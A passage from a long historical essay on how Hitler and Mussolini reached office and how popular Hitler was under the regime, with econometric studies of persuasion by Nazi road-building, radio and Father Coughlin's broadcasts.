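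Hindenburg then gave Hitler three days to find a majority in the Reichstag, on condition that Hindenburg pick the foreign and defense ministers. Hindenburg's advisers expected Hitler to fail and wanted the public to see it. Hitler declined and proposed to govern by presidential decree, as Brüning and Papen had. He also promised to keep the conservative foreign minister and to have Schleicher as defense minister, so he was already willing to share the cabinet if he could lead it. Hindenburg's office replied that a presidential cabinet under Hitler would inevitably become a party dictatorship. In his answer of 24 November, published as *Hitler Rejects Hindenburg's Offer of a Conference*, Hitler denied that he had asked for any such thing and insisted he would serve only within the constitution.

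### Schleicher defeats Papen, then himself

On 1 December, Papen again proposed governing without parliament for some months while he rewrote the constitution. Schleicher said this was unnecessary because he could find a majority by splitting the Nazi Party. He hoped to win over Gregor Strasser, one of its senior leaders. Hindenburg chose Papen's plan.

Schleicher got that decision reversed within a day by using a study in which his ministry concluded that the army could not keep order if the Nazis and the Communists both rose against the government. The danger seemed plausible because the two parties had just supported the same strike in Berlin. Papen's cabinet turned against him, and Hindenburg, unwilling to risk a civil war, made Schleicher chancellor.

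Schleicher's plan failed because Strasser resigned his party offices on 8 December without bringing a faction with him. In January, Schleicher asked Hindenburg for permission to dissolve the Reichstag and delay elections, essentially the plan he had stopped Papen from carrying out. Hindenburg refused on 23 January, as Weimarer Republik's *January 1933* records, and Schleicher resigned five days later. According to Papen's testimony, published by Harvard Law School, Hindenburg remembered the warning about civil war, which Schleicher had used in December to argue against Papen's plan.

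Papen had reason to present Hitler's appointment as unavoidable, since the court was trying him partly for his role in it. But other evidence, including Turner's, supports his account of the December dispute.

### The bargain of January 1933

On New Year's Day 1933, Hitler seemed finished. The *Frankfurter Zeitung* announced that the Nazi assault on the democratic state had failed. A writer in the *Berliner Tageblatt* imagined telling his grandchildren about Hitler as a man everyone used to talk about, and guessing that his first name had been Adalbert.

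Three days later, Hitler and Papen met for two hours in the Cologne house of a banker, Kurt von Schröder. In a sworn statement, *Banker Kurt Baron von Schröder's Report on a Meeting*, Schröder said that Papen had asked him to arrange the meeting and had proposed leading a government jointly with Hitler. According to Schröder, Hitler said he would accept Papen's followers as ministers if they supported his policies, which included removing Social Democrats, Communists and Jews from leading positions. Papen told the Nuremberg court that Hitler had initiated the meeting and that they had not discussed a government under Hitler. Schröder's version seems more credible because it fits better with what Papen did over the next few weeks.

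Schröder also said he had sounded out businessmen beforehand and that they generally wanted a strong man who would form a lasting government. He sympathized with the Nazis, so his impression is poor evidence of what German business as a whole wanted.

The Nazis still had to show that their party was not collapsing. They sent all their leading figures to campaign in Lippe-Detmold, a tiny state that voted on 15 January. The historian Martin Broszat describes this as an attempt to prove that the party had recovered from its losses in November. The party did well, and although the state had too few votes to affect national politics, the result may have strengthened Hitler's position in the talks.

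Hindenburg still wanted Papen as chancellor. Meissner said in a 1945 statement (*Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President*) that Papen persuaded the president to accept Hitler by arguing that the other right-wing parties in the cabinet would limit Hitler's freedom of action. Papen also argued, Meissner said, that the Nazis might revolt and start a civil war if Hindenburg missed this chance.

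The men involved wanted different things and had different ideas about how to control Hitler. The table summarizes the accounts of Turner, Meissner, Schröder and Papen.

| Person | What he wanted | What he thought would restrain Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| Hindenburg | A right-wing government, preferably under Papen | Conservative ministers, and his own choices for the army and foreign policy |
| Schleicher | A government that would not set the army against most of the country | The moderating effect of a share in government, or a split in the Nazi Party |
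| Papen | A return to power at Schleicher's expense | A cabinet with few Nazis, and joint meetings with the president |
| Hitler | The chancellorship, with use of the president's decree powers | |

The formal restraints on Hitler looked strong. Only three of the eleven ministers, including Hitler, were Nazis. Conservatives ran the economic ministries, and Hitler was supposed to report to Hindenburg only when Papen, his vice-chancellor, was present.

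The men who made the arrangement relied on keeping the number of Nazi ministers small and paid too little attention to which posts they held. Wilhelm Frick became interior minister, and Hermann Göring soon ran the interior ministry of Prussia, which controlled the police in three-fifths of the country. A government of Social Democrats and Catholics had run Prussia until July 1932, when Papen removed it by decree. The new defense minister, General Werner von Blomberg, was supposed to be another safeguard, but Meissner lists him among the people who had urged Hindenburg to appoint Hitler.

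### Whether it could have gone otherwise

Ian Kershaw, in *Hitler: 1889–1936 Hubris*, argues that Hitler might never have become chancellor if Hindenburg had let Schleicher do what he had earlier let Papen do. The economy was beginning to recover, and the Nazi movement might have broken up if it had stayed out of power much longer. Kershaw thinks mistakes by people with access to the president did more to make Hitler chancellor than anything Hitler did. A passage quoted in The Sunday Posts' *Why Was Hitler Appointed Chancellor?* (2017) describes Hitler's actions, which were constant agitation and holding out for the chancellorship, as "of only secondary importance".

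Turner similarly argues, according to Kirkus Reviews, that Hitler would not have become chancellor without Hindenburg's obtuseness, Schleicher's ineptitude and Papen's ambition. Neither historian thinks democracy would probably have survived without Hitler. Kershaw thinks the alternative could have been an authoritarian government, and Turner argues that even a military dictatorship would have been preferable to Hitler's.

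The case for contingency is strong here because Hindenburg had twice agreed to the same breach of the constitution for Papen that Schleicher wanted. But claims about what would have happened are hard to test, and Schleicher might have failed even with those powers.

### Mussolini's path to office

Italy's Fascists had much less electoral support when Mussolini took office than the Nazis had when Hitler did. They won no seats in the 1919 election, while the Socialists, who had opposed Italy's entry into the First World War, became the largest party with 32.3% of the vote. Mussolini was already an experienced agitator and newspaper editor. He had campaigned for the war in 1915, but Italy entered it because the king and the government chose to, even though most members of parliament and probably most Italians were against it.

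The Socialists' success frightened property owners. The Socialist Party had allied itself with Soviet Russia, workers occupied factories across the country in September 1920, and in that autumn's local elections the Socialists went from controlling 300 municipalities to 2,100. Mussolini rebuilt his movement around violence against the left. Armed squads attacked unions and Socialist councils, and landowners paid for protection from strikes. In February 1921 the prefect of Pavia, the government's representative there, reported that the local landowners' association was paying the Fascists large sums for this protection.

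The state often helped the Fascists. In Bologna in November 1920, Fascists killed ten Socialists after a Socialist election victory, and the prefect then dissolved the elected council. *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a template that Fascists followed elsewhere.

Giovanni Giolitti, the liberal prime minister, included the Fascists in his electoral alliance, the National Bloc, in 1921. He hoped to use them against a Socialist Party that had just split. But the Socialists kept most of their seats, Giolitti could not form a majority, and he resigned in July. The Fascists won only a few dozen of more than 500 seats, but running alongside the government's candidates had given them respectability.

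In late October 1922, about 25,000 Fascists marched on Rome. The prime minister, Luigi Facta, wanted to send troops to stop them, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused to approve martial law, and Facta resigned. On 29 October the king asked Mussolini to form a government, which included Liberals and Catholics as well as Fascists. Fascist lists won more than 65% of the vote in the 1924 election, after Mussolini had changed the electoral law in his favor and his supporters had spent years attacking their opponents.

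### The socialist threat and Fascist support

Historians disagree about whether fear of socialism drove people to fascism. Some have argued that Fascist voters were instead disappointed Socialists or members of an emerging middle class that older parties had excluded.

To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues used deaths among ordinary foot soldiers as an instrumental variable for Socialist support, much as Adena and colleagues used signal strength for radio listening. Their data cover 5,775 municipalities. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

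S(i) = γ × C(i) + controls

F(i) = α × Ŝ(i) + controls

C is the number of foot soldiers from municipality i who died in the war, relative to its male population, and S is the Socialist vote share in 1919. Ŝ is the value of S predicted in the first step. F is one of four measures of fascism: local party branches, violence, and the Fascist vote in 1921 and in 1924. The second step estimates α, the effect on fascism of the additional Socialist support that the deaths produced.

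The estimates for the first step imply that without these deaths the Socialists would have won about 6.5 percentage points less than the 31.6% they received in the sample. The second step links the Socialist threat to most of the Fascist violence of the early 1920s and to about a quarter of the rise in the Fascist vote between 1919 and 1924. Most of the effect on votes came from former supporters of right-wing and center-right parties. The effect was stronger where landowners were better organized and where there were more wealthy residents.

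Acemoglu and colleagues found no consistent link between veterans and Fascist support, which makes it less likely that war deaths helped the Fascists in some other way, such as by making veterans more nationalist. War deaths also did not predict fascism where the Socialists were weak, and they were unrelated to 16 characteristics of municipalities before 1919, including literacy, crime and strikes. These checks make the main finding fairly convincing. It is less clear that the same effect applies to Socialist support with other causes, such as long-established unions. The 1924 vote also partly reflects intimidation.

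The study's findings match the pattern in Germany, where the Nazis also took many voters from the older right and few from the left. They suggest that Mussolini's talent was not enough by itself, since he had that talent in 1919, when he had no program that landowners would pay for and won no seats.

### Votes as a condition

The timing is strong evidence against the idea that Hitler's popularity forced Hindenburg to appoint him. Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor two weeks after the Nazi Party's best result in a free election, then appointed him less than three months after the party had lost two million votes. By then, Papen was advocating for Hitler, Schleicher's chancellorship had failed, and Hitler had agreed to a cabinet with few Nazis in it.

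Still, nobody would have bargained with Hitler if he had not had so many voters. After the 1928 election the Nazis had 12 seats, and no chancellor needed their help. In November 1932 they had 196 of 584 seats and the Communists had 100. Together the two parties could outvote all the others by 296 to 288, so no government could have a majority without the support of one of them. Nazi votes let Hitler obstruct any government that depended on parliament, but they were not enough for him to form one alone.

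The Communists shared this blocking power, but neither Papen nor Schleicher offered them ministries. Conservatives wanted Hitler's voters to support a nationalist government that excluded the left. To be offered ministries, a party therefore needed a large following and had to be acceptable to the people around Hindenburg. The Depression, Nazi organization and campaigning all helped create the Nazis' following, so even speeches with small effects could have contributed indirectly to the bargain.

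In Italy, violence mattered more than votes. The Fascists had few seats, but their squads controlled large areas of the countryside, and they had many allies among landowners and officials. The March on Rome probably would not have brought Mussolini to power if the king had been willing to use the army. Historians still dispute how much the king refused out of fear of the marchers and how much because he preferred Mussolini to the alternatives.

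### What kind of persuasion this was

Hitler's skill at addressing crowds did little to persuade Hindenburg, who turned him down in person in August and rejected his proposals again in November. Papen did most of the persuading in January, and the president's affection for him was more useful than eloquence. Turner writes that Papen never spoke in the Prussian parliament during his years as a member.

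Hindenburg already wanted an authoritarian government, so Papen did not have to convert him to the idea. Hindenburg did not have to admire Hitler either, only to believe that Hitler would be under control and that the alternatives were worse. An offer of cabinet seats and a warning of civil war also differ from the arguments in a campaign speech, because they change what the listener expects to happen more than what he values.

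The conservatives' belief that they could control Hitler was partly their own mistake. Schleicher expected governing to change the Nazis as it had changed the Social Democrats, who had grown under Bismarck's persecution but became more moderate and less popular after they entered government in 1918. His argument had some merit, but it relied on one example, and the Social Democrats, unlike the Nazis, had not been trying to abolish elections. Arnold Brecht, a senior official of the Weimar period, later blamed Hindenburg, Papen and Schleicher for political folly, not for intending to give Hitler total power.

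Hitler encouraged the mistake. Turner writes that Hitler could seem courteous and even humble with influential people, and that he hid his aims from those who did not share them. According to Kirkus Reviews, Turner holds that Papen relied on Hitler's false assurances. Kershaw may therefore understate Hitler's part somewhat. Deceiving a few people in private also takes skill, but Hitler's deception worked on men who had much to gain from believing him. They had less excuse than most voters, because Hitler had already broken his promise to tolerate Papen's government.

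Hitler came closest to winning someone over in person with the president's son, Oskar von Hindenburg, who had opposed the Nazis. On 22 January, Oskar and Meissner went secretly by taxi to the house of Joachim von Ribbentrop, a Nazi supporter, where Hitler spoke to Oskar alone for about an hour. On the way home Oskar said only that there was "no help for it" and that the Nazis had to be in the government. Meissner thought Hitler had put Oskar under a spell, but Meissner had not heard the conversation, and Hitler may just as well have threatened Oskar or offered him something.

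## Why Hitler's popularity grew once he was in power

Hitler became chancellor without the support of most Germans. Even in March 1933, when his government controlled the police and the radio, his party won less than half the vote. Yet Kershaw (2018) writes in *Der Hitler Mythos* that hardly any political leader has been as popular with his own people as Hitler was in the ten years after he took office. The Nazi Party was never nearly as popular as he was.

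Kershaw, who first published the book in English in 1987, explains the difference by what he calls the "Hitler myth", a heroic image based on qualities and motives Hitler mostly did not have. Hitler guarded this image carefully and did not want people to see him wearing glasses or playing a sport he was not good at. Goebbels presented Hitler's unmarried life as a sacrifice for the nation.

Many Germans had wanted a heroic leader long before they heard of Hitler. Between 1900 and 1910, admirers of Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who had united Germany, put up about 500 towers in his memory. A nationalist book of 1912, which went through five editions in two years, called for a strong leader whom the people could follow. Part of Hitler's charisma therefore came from his followers' existing wish for such a leader.

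### Secret reports on the public mood

Nobody can quantify Hitler's popularity at any given date. Historians judge it mainly from two sets of secret reports. Police, officials, party offices and the SD (the security service of the SS) reported to their superiors on what people were saying. Members of the banned Social Democratic Party sent reports to its leaders in exile, known as Sopade.

The two sets of reports have different biases. Praise of Hitler in police reports is hard to interpret because people were careful about what they said of him and officials did not want to annoy their superiors. In *Inside Nazi Germany*, Peukert (1989) notes that the Gestapo sometimes seems to have exaggerated discontent to support its own demands. Sopade's informants worked mostly among industrial workers and liked to find signs of opposition. The reports are therefore most convincing when they go against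 their writers' interests, as when Sopade admitted that many workers admired Hitler.

Kershaw has another reason to think the early praise was mostly real. Criticism of Hitler is rare in the reports of the 1930s but becomes more common from the middle of the war, when even listening to a foreign radio station could carry the death penalty. If fear alone had kept people quiet earlier, it should have kept them quiet then too. The argument is good but not decisive, since people may also speak more freely once they think a regime is losing.

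### Credit for Hitler, blame for the party

Local Nazi officials were widely unpopular for their corruption and arrogance. *The Hitler Myth* (Kershaw, 1985) describes how many Germans did not hold this against Hitler because they believed his subordinates hid it from him. *The Sopade Report on the Mood among Workers (September 1938)*, from German History in Documents and Images, records that some workers had only contempt for the system, while others said there were "a lot of things Adolf does not himself know about".

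In June 1934, Hitler had the leaders of the SA, his own stormtroopers, murdered along with several conservatives, including Schleicher. According to German History in Documents and Images, Goebbels announced the next day that Schleicher and the SA's leader, Ernst Röhm, had been plotting a "second revolution". The Nazi press also dwelt on Röhm's homosexuality. Kershaw finds that the murders were hugely popular, and that even opponents of the regime acknowledged this. Many people disliked the SA and saw the killings as a defence of law and order.

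A police report from Kassel, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Public Reaction to the Purge of the SA*, describes only praise for Hitler in public. The police also complained that grumbling was "in high gear", even inside the party and among previously loyal people. The public praise is weak evidence of enthusiasm by itself, because Hitler had just shown what could happen to people who crossed him. An American news agency reported a different mood in the capital in Asbury Park Press' *Sympathy for Nazi Victims Shown Guardedly in Berlin* (1934).

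### From the Rhineland to Stalingrad

In March 1936 Hitler sent about 30,000 soldiers into the Rhineland, a border region that treaties required Germany to keep free of troops. It was his riskiest move so far, and German History in Documents and Images notes that French troops could have stopped it quickly. But France overestimated German strength and would not act without Britain. Hitler insisted that he wanted peace. According to Sopade reports summarized by the World War II Multimedia Database, many workers who had once opposed the Nazis approved of the move. In a referendum that month, the official vote in favor was over 98.9%, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Düsseldorf Residents Greet German Troops during the Occupation of the Rhineland*. That figure is weak evidence of Hitler's popularity, because the regime controlled voting much more tightly than it had in 1934.

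In February 1938, a month before Germany annexed Austria, Sopade concluded that most of the nation approved of Hitler on two vital questions, because he had created work and made Germany strong. The assessment, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nazi Party*, also found widespread discontent over daily life and doubts about whether the regime would last. In November 1935 Sopade had reported that some people thought the Nazis were too firmly established to remove, so some apparent support was probably resignation.

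Annexing Austria and then the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, added to Hitler's reputation as a statesman who won without bloodshed. This mattered because most Germans feared another war. When war came in autumn 1939, the *SOPADE Report* in German History in Documents and Images found no enthusiasm for it. But Hitler's popularity peaked in 1940, when Germany defeated France within weeks after failing to do so in four years of the First World War.

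Hitler's popularity began to fall in the winter of 1941–42, when the campaign against the Soviet Union went wrong, and fell much faster after the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, for which many people blamed him personally. In January 1943 the SD reported that large parts of the population no longer considered the press their best source of information. They worked out what was happening from rumors, soldiers' stories and letters from the front. People joked that year that there would soon be more butter because the portraits of Hitler were being taken out of their frames. The German word for taking a picture out of its frame also means skimming cream. At a war memorial ceremony in a small Bavarian town in March 1945, an officer called for a "Sieg Heil" for Hitler, and neither the soldiers nor the civilians responded.

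The decline in Hitler's popularity is better evidence about the power of persuasion than its rise. In the 1930s he had both a near-monopoly of propaganda and a run of successes, so either could explain his popularity. After 1941 he still had the near-monopoly but no longer had the successes. If messages alone had sustained his popularity, it should have fallen much less. Hitler also spoke to the public less after Stalingrad, but Kershaw attributes this to his having no more successes to announce. Weber's account of charisma would predict that his popularity would fall once the successes stopped.

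Hitler's image did delay the fall in his popularity. People blamed the party for some time before they blamed him, and his popularity briefly recovered after the attempt on his life in July 1944.

Hitler's popularity also depended on propaganda that credited him with successes, because people could not see for themselves who had caused them. The economic recovery is the clearest example. Peukert points out that a mild upturn had already begun in 1932, and that the early fall in unemployment came partly from sending the jobless to labor camps for minimal wages. Full employment arrived only with the large rearmament projects of 1936–37. Between 1933 and the end of 1935, prices of meat, butter, fats and oils around Dortmund had risen by 50 to 100% in places. Any chancellor who took office in January 1933 would probably have presided over some recovery, but Hitler's propagandists told the country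 that it was his doing.

### Roads and votes

*Highway to Hitler* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2026) provides the best measurement of how message and achievement worked together. It examines how building the Autobahn, Germany's motorway network, affected support for the regime between November 1933 and August 1934.

The first of these votes was a parliamentary election with only the Nazi list on the ballot. Voters could oppose it only by spoiling their ballots or staying at home, and 92% of votes went to the Nazis. The second was a referendum, after Hindenburg's death, on making Hitler president as well as chancellor. This time people could vote "no", and 89.9% voted "yes". Neither vote was free, but opposition varied widely between cities. In November 1933, 36.5% of voters in Lübeck refused to support the Nazi list, compared with less than 1% in some cities.

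About 3,000 men were building the Autobahn in November 1933, and 59,000 were by August 1934. Goebbels had work start in many places at once, which let more people see construction but delayed the first usable road. No section opened to traffic until 1935.

Voigtländer and Voth compared 3,231 towns and cities. Because the two ballots asked different questions, they rescaled each result so that the average town scored 0 and one standard deviation equaled 1. In simplified form, their model is

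ΔN(i) = a + β × log D(i) + controls

ΔN is the change in town i's rescaled pro-Nazi vote, and D is its distance in kilometers from the nearest construction. If building roads increased support, β should be negative. It is −0.095 with no controls and −0.039 with the full set. These estimates imply that the change in support was, respectively, 2.8 and 1.1 percentage points higher in a town 1 km from construction than in one 100 km away. Support fell in most places, so this mostly means that towns near the roads lost less of it.

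Distance from the future roads had no clear relationship with the Nazi vote in any of the earlier elections Voigtländer and Voth examined, going back to 1924. This makes it less likely that the Nazis chose routes through places that were already warming to them.

They also used an instrumental variable based on terrain. For 39 pairs of cities that planners wanted to connect, they calculated the cheapest route given the slopes and rivers between them. Towns on these routes were more likely to get a road simply because of their location. Construction had begun near 57% of towns within 20 km of a route, compared with 11% of the others. The method excludes the cities at either end, which planners may have chosen for political reasons. The estimated effect is about twice as large as in the simple comparison, perhaps because old maps show the location of construction imprecisely. Distance from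 railways and rivers had no consistent effect, so the result does not seem to come from good transport links in general.

### How large the effect was

The published persuasion rate of 8 to 17% is much higher than the gain of 1 to 3 percentage points because it counts only people who did not already support the regime. The figures imply that this group was only about 15% of eligible voters, so a gain of 2.3 points amounts to about 16% of them.

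The rate also comes from comparing towns right beside construction with towns 100 km away. When Voigtländer and Voth compare all towns within 20 km of construction with all those farther away, the gain is about 0.9 points and the persuasion rate is 6%. The nearer towns held about 59% of the sample's population, so the local effect averages roughly half a point across all the towns. They conclude that the roads changed the minds of more than 10% of Germans who had opposed the regime, but the local comparison does not support a figure that high for the whole country. The national effect could have been larger if news of the roads also won over people far from them, which this comparison would not measure.

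### Why radio mattered

Jobs do not seem to explain why support for the regime rose more near the roads. In the 253 cities with suitable data, support rose more where unemployment fell more, but unemployment did not fall faster near the roads. Road sections that the government had approved but not yet begun had about the same effect on support as those under construction. Few Germans owned cars, and the effect was no larger where more people owned them.

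The roads seem to have worked as evidence for a claim that people kept hearing on the radio, that the new government was getting things done. Where the signal was weak, distance from construction made little difference. With R as the share of people who listened to the radio, predicted from signal strength, the relevant part of the model becomes

ΔN(i) = 3.325 × R(i) + (0.093 − 0.586 × R(i)) × log D(i) + …

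When R is about 0.16, the bracket is zero and being near a road brings no gain. When R is 0.40, the bracket is −0.14, and Voigtländer and Voth put the persuasion rate at about 30%.

In the same equation, the effect of radio also depended on distance from road construction. An extra 10 percentage points of listeners was associated with a gain of 0.33 standard deviations in a town 1 km from construction, but only 0.06 in a town 100 km away. Broadcasts and road building each did little without the other. This is the clearest case so far of message and circumstance strengthening each other's effects.

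The result is less certain than the equation suggests. In the half of towns with weaker signals, the estimated effect of distance is −0.021, with a 95% range of about −0.06 to +0.02. That range includes the average effect estimated with similar controls for all towns. The data do show fairly well that the effect was larger where reception was good.

Other differences between places show who responded. The table gives, in standard deviations, how much more a town 1 km from construction gained than one 100 km away, calculated from the published coefficients.

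| Type of place | Extra gain | Opposite type | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong radio signal | 0.40 | Weak radio signal | 0.10 |
| Unstable state government before 1933 | 0.52 | Stable state government | 0.14 |
| Low Nazi vote, March 1933 | 0.64 | High Nazi vote | 0.31 |
| Low Communist vote, March 1933 | 0.70 | High Communist vote | 0.21 |
| Catholic majority | 0.82 | Catholic minority | 0.25 |

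The Hamburg marches and the antisemitic broadcasts worked best where people already leaned towards the message, whereas the roads worked best in Catholic and politically moderate places that had resisted the Nazis. This may be partly because those places had more opponents left to win over. But visible achievements may also have persuaded people whom Nazi ideology had put off, since they could vote "yes" without adopting it if they thought Hitler was governing well.

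### Whether fear explains the votes

Intimidation could explain these results only if it increased more in towns near the roads. Voigtländer and Voth give several reasons to doubt that it did. Local bosses who forged results were unlikely to report falling support, and they did not need good radio reception to threaten people. Turnout rose only slightly more near the roads, and the effect remains when nonvoters are left out. Tests for suspicious digit patterns in the vote counts gave mixed results, but no sign of more fraud near construction.

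These checks address ballot forgery better than voters' fear. Someone who saw the roads being built and heard about them every day might have concluded that the regime was there to stay and that voting "no" was pointless or dangerous. Such coordination would also have been strongest where roads and radio coincided. Voigtländer and Voth consider this possible but less likely, because the regime was so popular in later years. This is not a strong argument, since fear also makes that later popularity hard to measure.

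### What Germans said after the war

Germans surveyed in the 1950s no longer had to fear Nazi terror when they gave their opinions of Hitler. Voigtländer and Voth cite a 1955 survey in which almost half agreed that, without the war, Hitler would have ranked among the country's greatest statesmen. In another survey, about 10% said that he was the greatest statesman of all time despite the war, and that people would recognize this only in the future.

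Nobody gave these answers out of fear of the Gestapo, so it is hard to believe that his earlier popularity was all pretense. But they measure his reputation ten years after his death, not his support in 1938. The first question invited people to set aside the war, which was the main reason to condemn him. Many of the regime's victims were dead or in exile and could not take part. People also remembered the 1930s more fondly than they had experienced them. Peukert argues that they later recalled those years as prosperous because they compared them with the Depression and the war, though at the time they had complained constantly about shortages and prices.

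## Father Coughlin and Huey Long in Depression America

Charles Coughlin and Huey Long never ran a national government, so unlike Hitler in the 1930s, they could not take credit for a recovery or a foreign triumph. They did have a severe depression, mass audiences and unusual talent as speakers. Neither came close to taking power, which suggests that these three factors are not enough to bring a demagogue to power.

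In *Voices of Protest*, Brinkley (1982) traces the appeal of both men to an old American wish to protect individuals and small communities from distant banks and corporations. Resentment of these institutions was vague in the 1920s. The Depression gave it an economic target, and Long and Coughlin told people whom to blame. On this account, the two men mostly stirred up a grievance their followers already had.

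Brinkley rejects the view that the two men led an irrational, fascist-style mass. He also disagrees with Long's biographer T. Harry Williams, who saw Long as a force for progressive change. But the evidence is limited, because neither man left significant papers and modern opinion polling did not yet exist. Brinkley relies heavily on letters from followers, and people who write to politicians are not typical listeners.

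### How Coughlin built an audience and lost an election

In 1926 Coughlin was the priest of a new church in Royal Oak, a suburb of Detroit. It had 600 seats but only 32 Catholic families to fill them. Two weeks after it was completed, the Ku Klux Klan burned a cross on the lawn. Coughlin persuaded a Detroit station to broadcast his sermons, partly to raise money. The first broadcast brought him five letters, but before long he was getting thousands a week.

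Coughlin kept mainly to religion until January 1930, when he attacked communism on the air. By that autumn, when he joined the national network CBS, his main subjects were greed and unemployment. According to Brinkley, other public figures offered much the same vague radicalism without getting a comparable response. This is good evidence that both Coughlin's skill and the Depression mattered. The novelist Wallace Stegner said he had "a voice made for promises". Coughlin was also lucky, because radio was new and few politicians had learned to use it.

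*Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion* (Wang 2021) puts Father Coughlin's audience at 30 million a week. In a Gallup poll of April 1938, about 30% of respondents outside the South said they had listened to him regularly before the 1936 election, though they were recalling habits from well over a year earlier.

Coughlin at first used the slogan "Roosevelt or Ruin" to support Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in 1933. Wang classified every mention of Roosevelt in the surviving transcripts. In 1933, 66% were favorable and none were hostile. In 1936, almost 80% were hostile and none were favorable.

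Many of Coughlin's followers did not turn against Roosevelt with him. Coughlin admitted to reporters that thousands of members of his organization, the National Union for Social Justice, had threatened to leave if he criticized the president. One told him, "I am for the President first, last and always". Much of Brinkley's evidence comes from letters to the White House, whose writers probably had more faith in Roosevelt than other Coughlin supporters did. But the 1936 election also suggests that many of Coughlin's followers stayed loyal to Roosevelt.

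That June, Coughlin helped found the Union Party and chose its presidential candidate, William Lemke, a little-known congressman from North Dakota. Coughlin promised to leave the radio if he could not deliver nine million votes. Lemke got 892,378, less than 2% of the total. The National Union had claimed 8.5 million members the year before, so at least 89% of the claimed members either did not exist or did not vote for Lemke. Some could not vote for him because the party failed to get on the ballot in 14 states, including New York and California.

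Coughlin's large crowds had been a poor guide to votes. Nearly 100,000 people came to hear him in Chicago that September, and an earlier rally had filled all 18,000 seats at Madison Square Garden. His success in that spring's congressional primaries was misleading too. Twelve of the 32 candidates he backed in Pennsylvania won, but ten of them were incumbents.

### How many votes Coughlin cost Roosevelt

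Lemke's result does not measure Coughlin's whole influence, because listeners could turn against Roosevelt without voting for Lemke. Wang looked for this effect by comparing Roosevelt's vote in 1,978 counties outside the South. Like Adena and colleagues, he used signal strength in place of data on who listened. In simplified form, his model is

V(i) = β × S(i) + γ × F(i) + controls

V is Roosevelt's share of the vote in county i, and S is the predicted strength of Coughlin's signal there, measured in standard deviations. F is the strength the signal would have had if the ground were smooth. Two counties at the same distance from equally powerful transmitters have the same F, so any difference in S comes from hills along the way. Hills between a county and a distant transmitter are unlikely to affect the county's politics by themselves.

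Wang estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts lowered Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% range of 1.3 to 3.5. The loss was between 1.0 and 2.1 points when Wang compared neighboring counties that would have received similar signals if no terrain had been in the way. Including the South reduced the estimate to 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Coughlin therefore probably reduced Roosevelt's vote, but the size of the estimated effect depends on which counties are compared.

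To calculate a persuasion rate, Wang also needed to know how much a stronger signal increased listening. He estimated from the Gallup poll that one standard deviation added 12.1 percentage points to the share of regular listeners. He then predicted that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote in these counties without Coughlin. The rate is

f = 0.024 / (0.121 × 0.707) = 0.28

So about 28% of regular listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt did not, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 46%.

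The estimate that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote without Coughlin is hard to believe. He won 58.4%, so it implies that Coughlin reduced his share by 12 points. But if 30% of people listened regularly and Coughlin turned 28% of the Roosevelt supporters among them, the loss would be only about 6 points. The 12-point figure comes from assuming that every county had the weakest signal in the sample, although most had a much stronger one. Correcting this would raise the persuasion rate only slightly, from 28% to about 31%.

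More seriously, the calculation counts only regular listeners as having heard Coughlin. If his broadcasts also swayed occasional listeners, the true rate is lower. The Gallup data also give only each respondent's state, so they are a crude guide to listening in particular counties.

In *Demagoguery on the airwaves*, an American Economic Association interview (2021), Wang notes that 28% is high for news media. It is also well above the rate of under 10% that Adena and colleagues estimated for Nazi radio in March 1933, but below the 36.8% they estimated for broadcasts urging Germans not to vote for extremists. Coughlin also told people whom to reject, which seems easier than winning them over.

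The election results support this interpretation, because the damage Coughlin did to Roosevelt mostly helped the Republicans, a party he did not lead. In a county with an average share of Catholics, a signal one standard deviation stronger added about 2.0 percentage points to the vote share of the Republican candidate, Alf Landon, and only 0.2 to Lemke's. Turnout hardly changed.

Catholics seem to have responded more. In the quarter of counties with the largest Catholic populations, Roosevelt lost 3.4 points per standard deviation and the persuasion rate was 38%. Lemke also gained more where there were more Catholics. Perhaps Catholics trusted a priest, although several senior clergymen publicly opposed his campaign. Wang also found weaker effects where more people could read.

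These results are consistent with Brinkley's account of followers who stayed loyal to Roosevelt. At a persuasion rate of 28%, more than seven in ten of the regular listeners inclined to vote for Roosevelt still did.

Effects of this size may not require an exceptional speaker. ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* describes a study of several conservative radio shows between 1950 and 1970. Republican House candidates gained almost two percentage points in counties where the shows were newly on the air. The comparison is loose because getting a new show differs from receiving a signal one standard deviation stronger.

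Wang also finds that places more exposed to Coughlin in 1936 remained less favorable to Roosevelt in 1940 and 1944. The estimated effects are larger than in 1936, although Coughlin was off the air by then. His listeners may have kept the opinions he had given them, or voters there may have had other reasons to turn against Roosevelt, such as opposition to his policy on the war in Europe.

### Open antisemitism and the end of Coughlin's reach

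Coughlin soon broke his promise to stop broadcasting. From 1938 he was openly antisemitic. His newspaper serialized the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery about a supposed Jewish plot to rule the world, and he defended Nazism as a protection against communism. Brinkley stresses that most of his earlier listeners had heard little of this, and that his influence was already declining. His huge audience of the mid-1930s therefore does not show that tens of millions of Americans wanted to hear attacks on Jews.

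The later broadcasts may still have had an effect. In 1940, according to FBI records Wang used, about 43 of 736 cities outside the South had a branch of the German-American Bund, the country's leading pro-Nazi organization. A broadcast signal one standard deviation stronger made a city 11.7 percentage points more likely to have a branch, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 20 points.

Wang also checked the Bund's predecessor in 1934, before Coughlin's antisemitic turn, and found no clear link between its branches and his later radio signal. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because only about 14 of the cities had a branch. A few committed people could start one, so branches are weak evidence of what most listeners thought of Jews. The broadcasts may have encouraged existing Nazi sympathizers to organize.

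Counties where Coughlin's radio signal was one standard deviation stronger in 1939 also bought roughly a sixth fewer war bonds per person in 1944. Coughlin had opposed American entry into the war, so his broadcasts may have reduced purchases, but these counties may also have always been more isolationist.

Broadcasters and the Church could restrict Coughlin's access to an audience, but for years he found ways around them.

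| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1931 | CBS | Asked Coughlin to tone down his sermons; he attacked censorship on the air instead |
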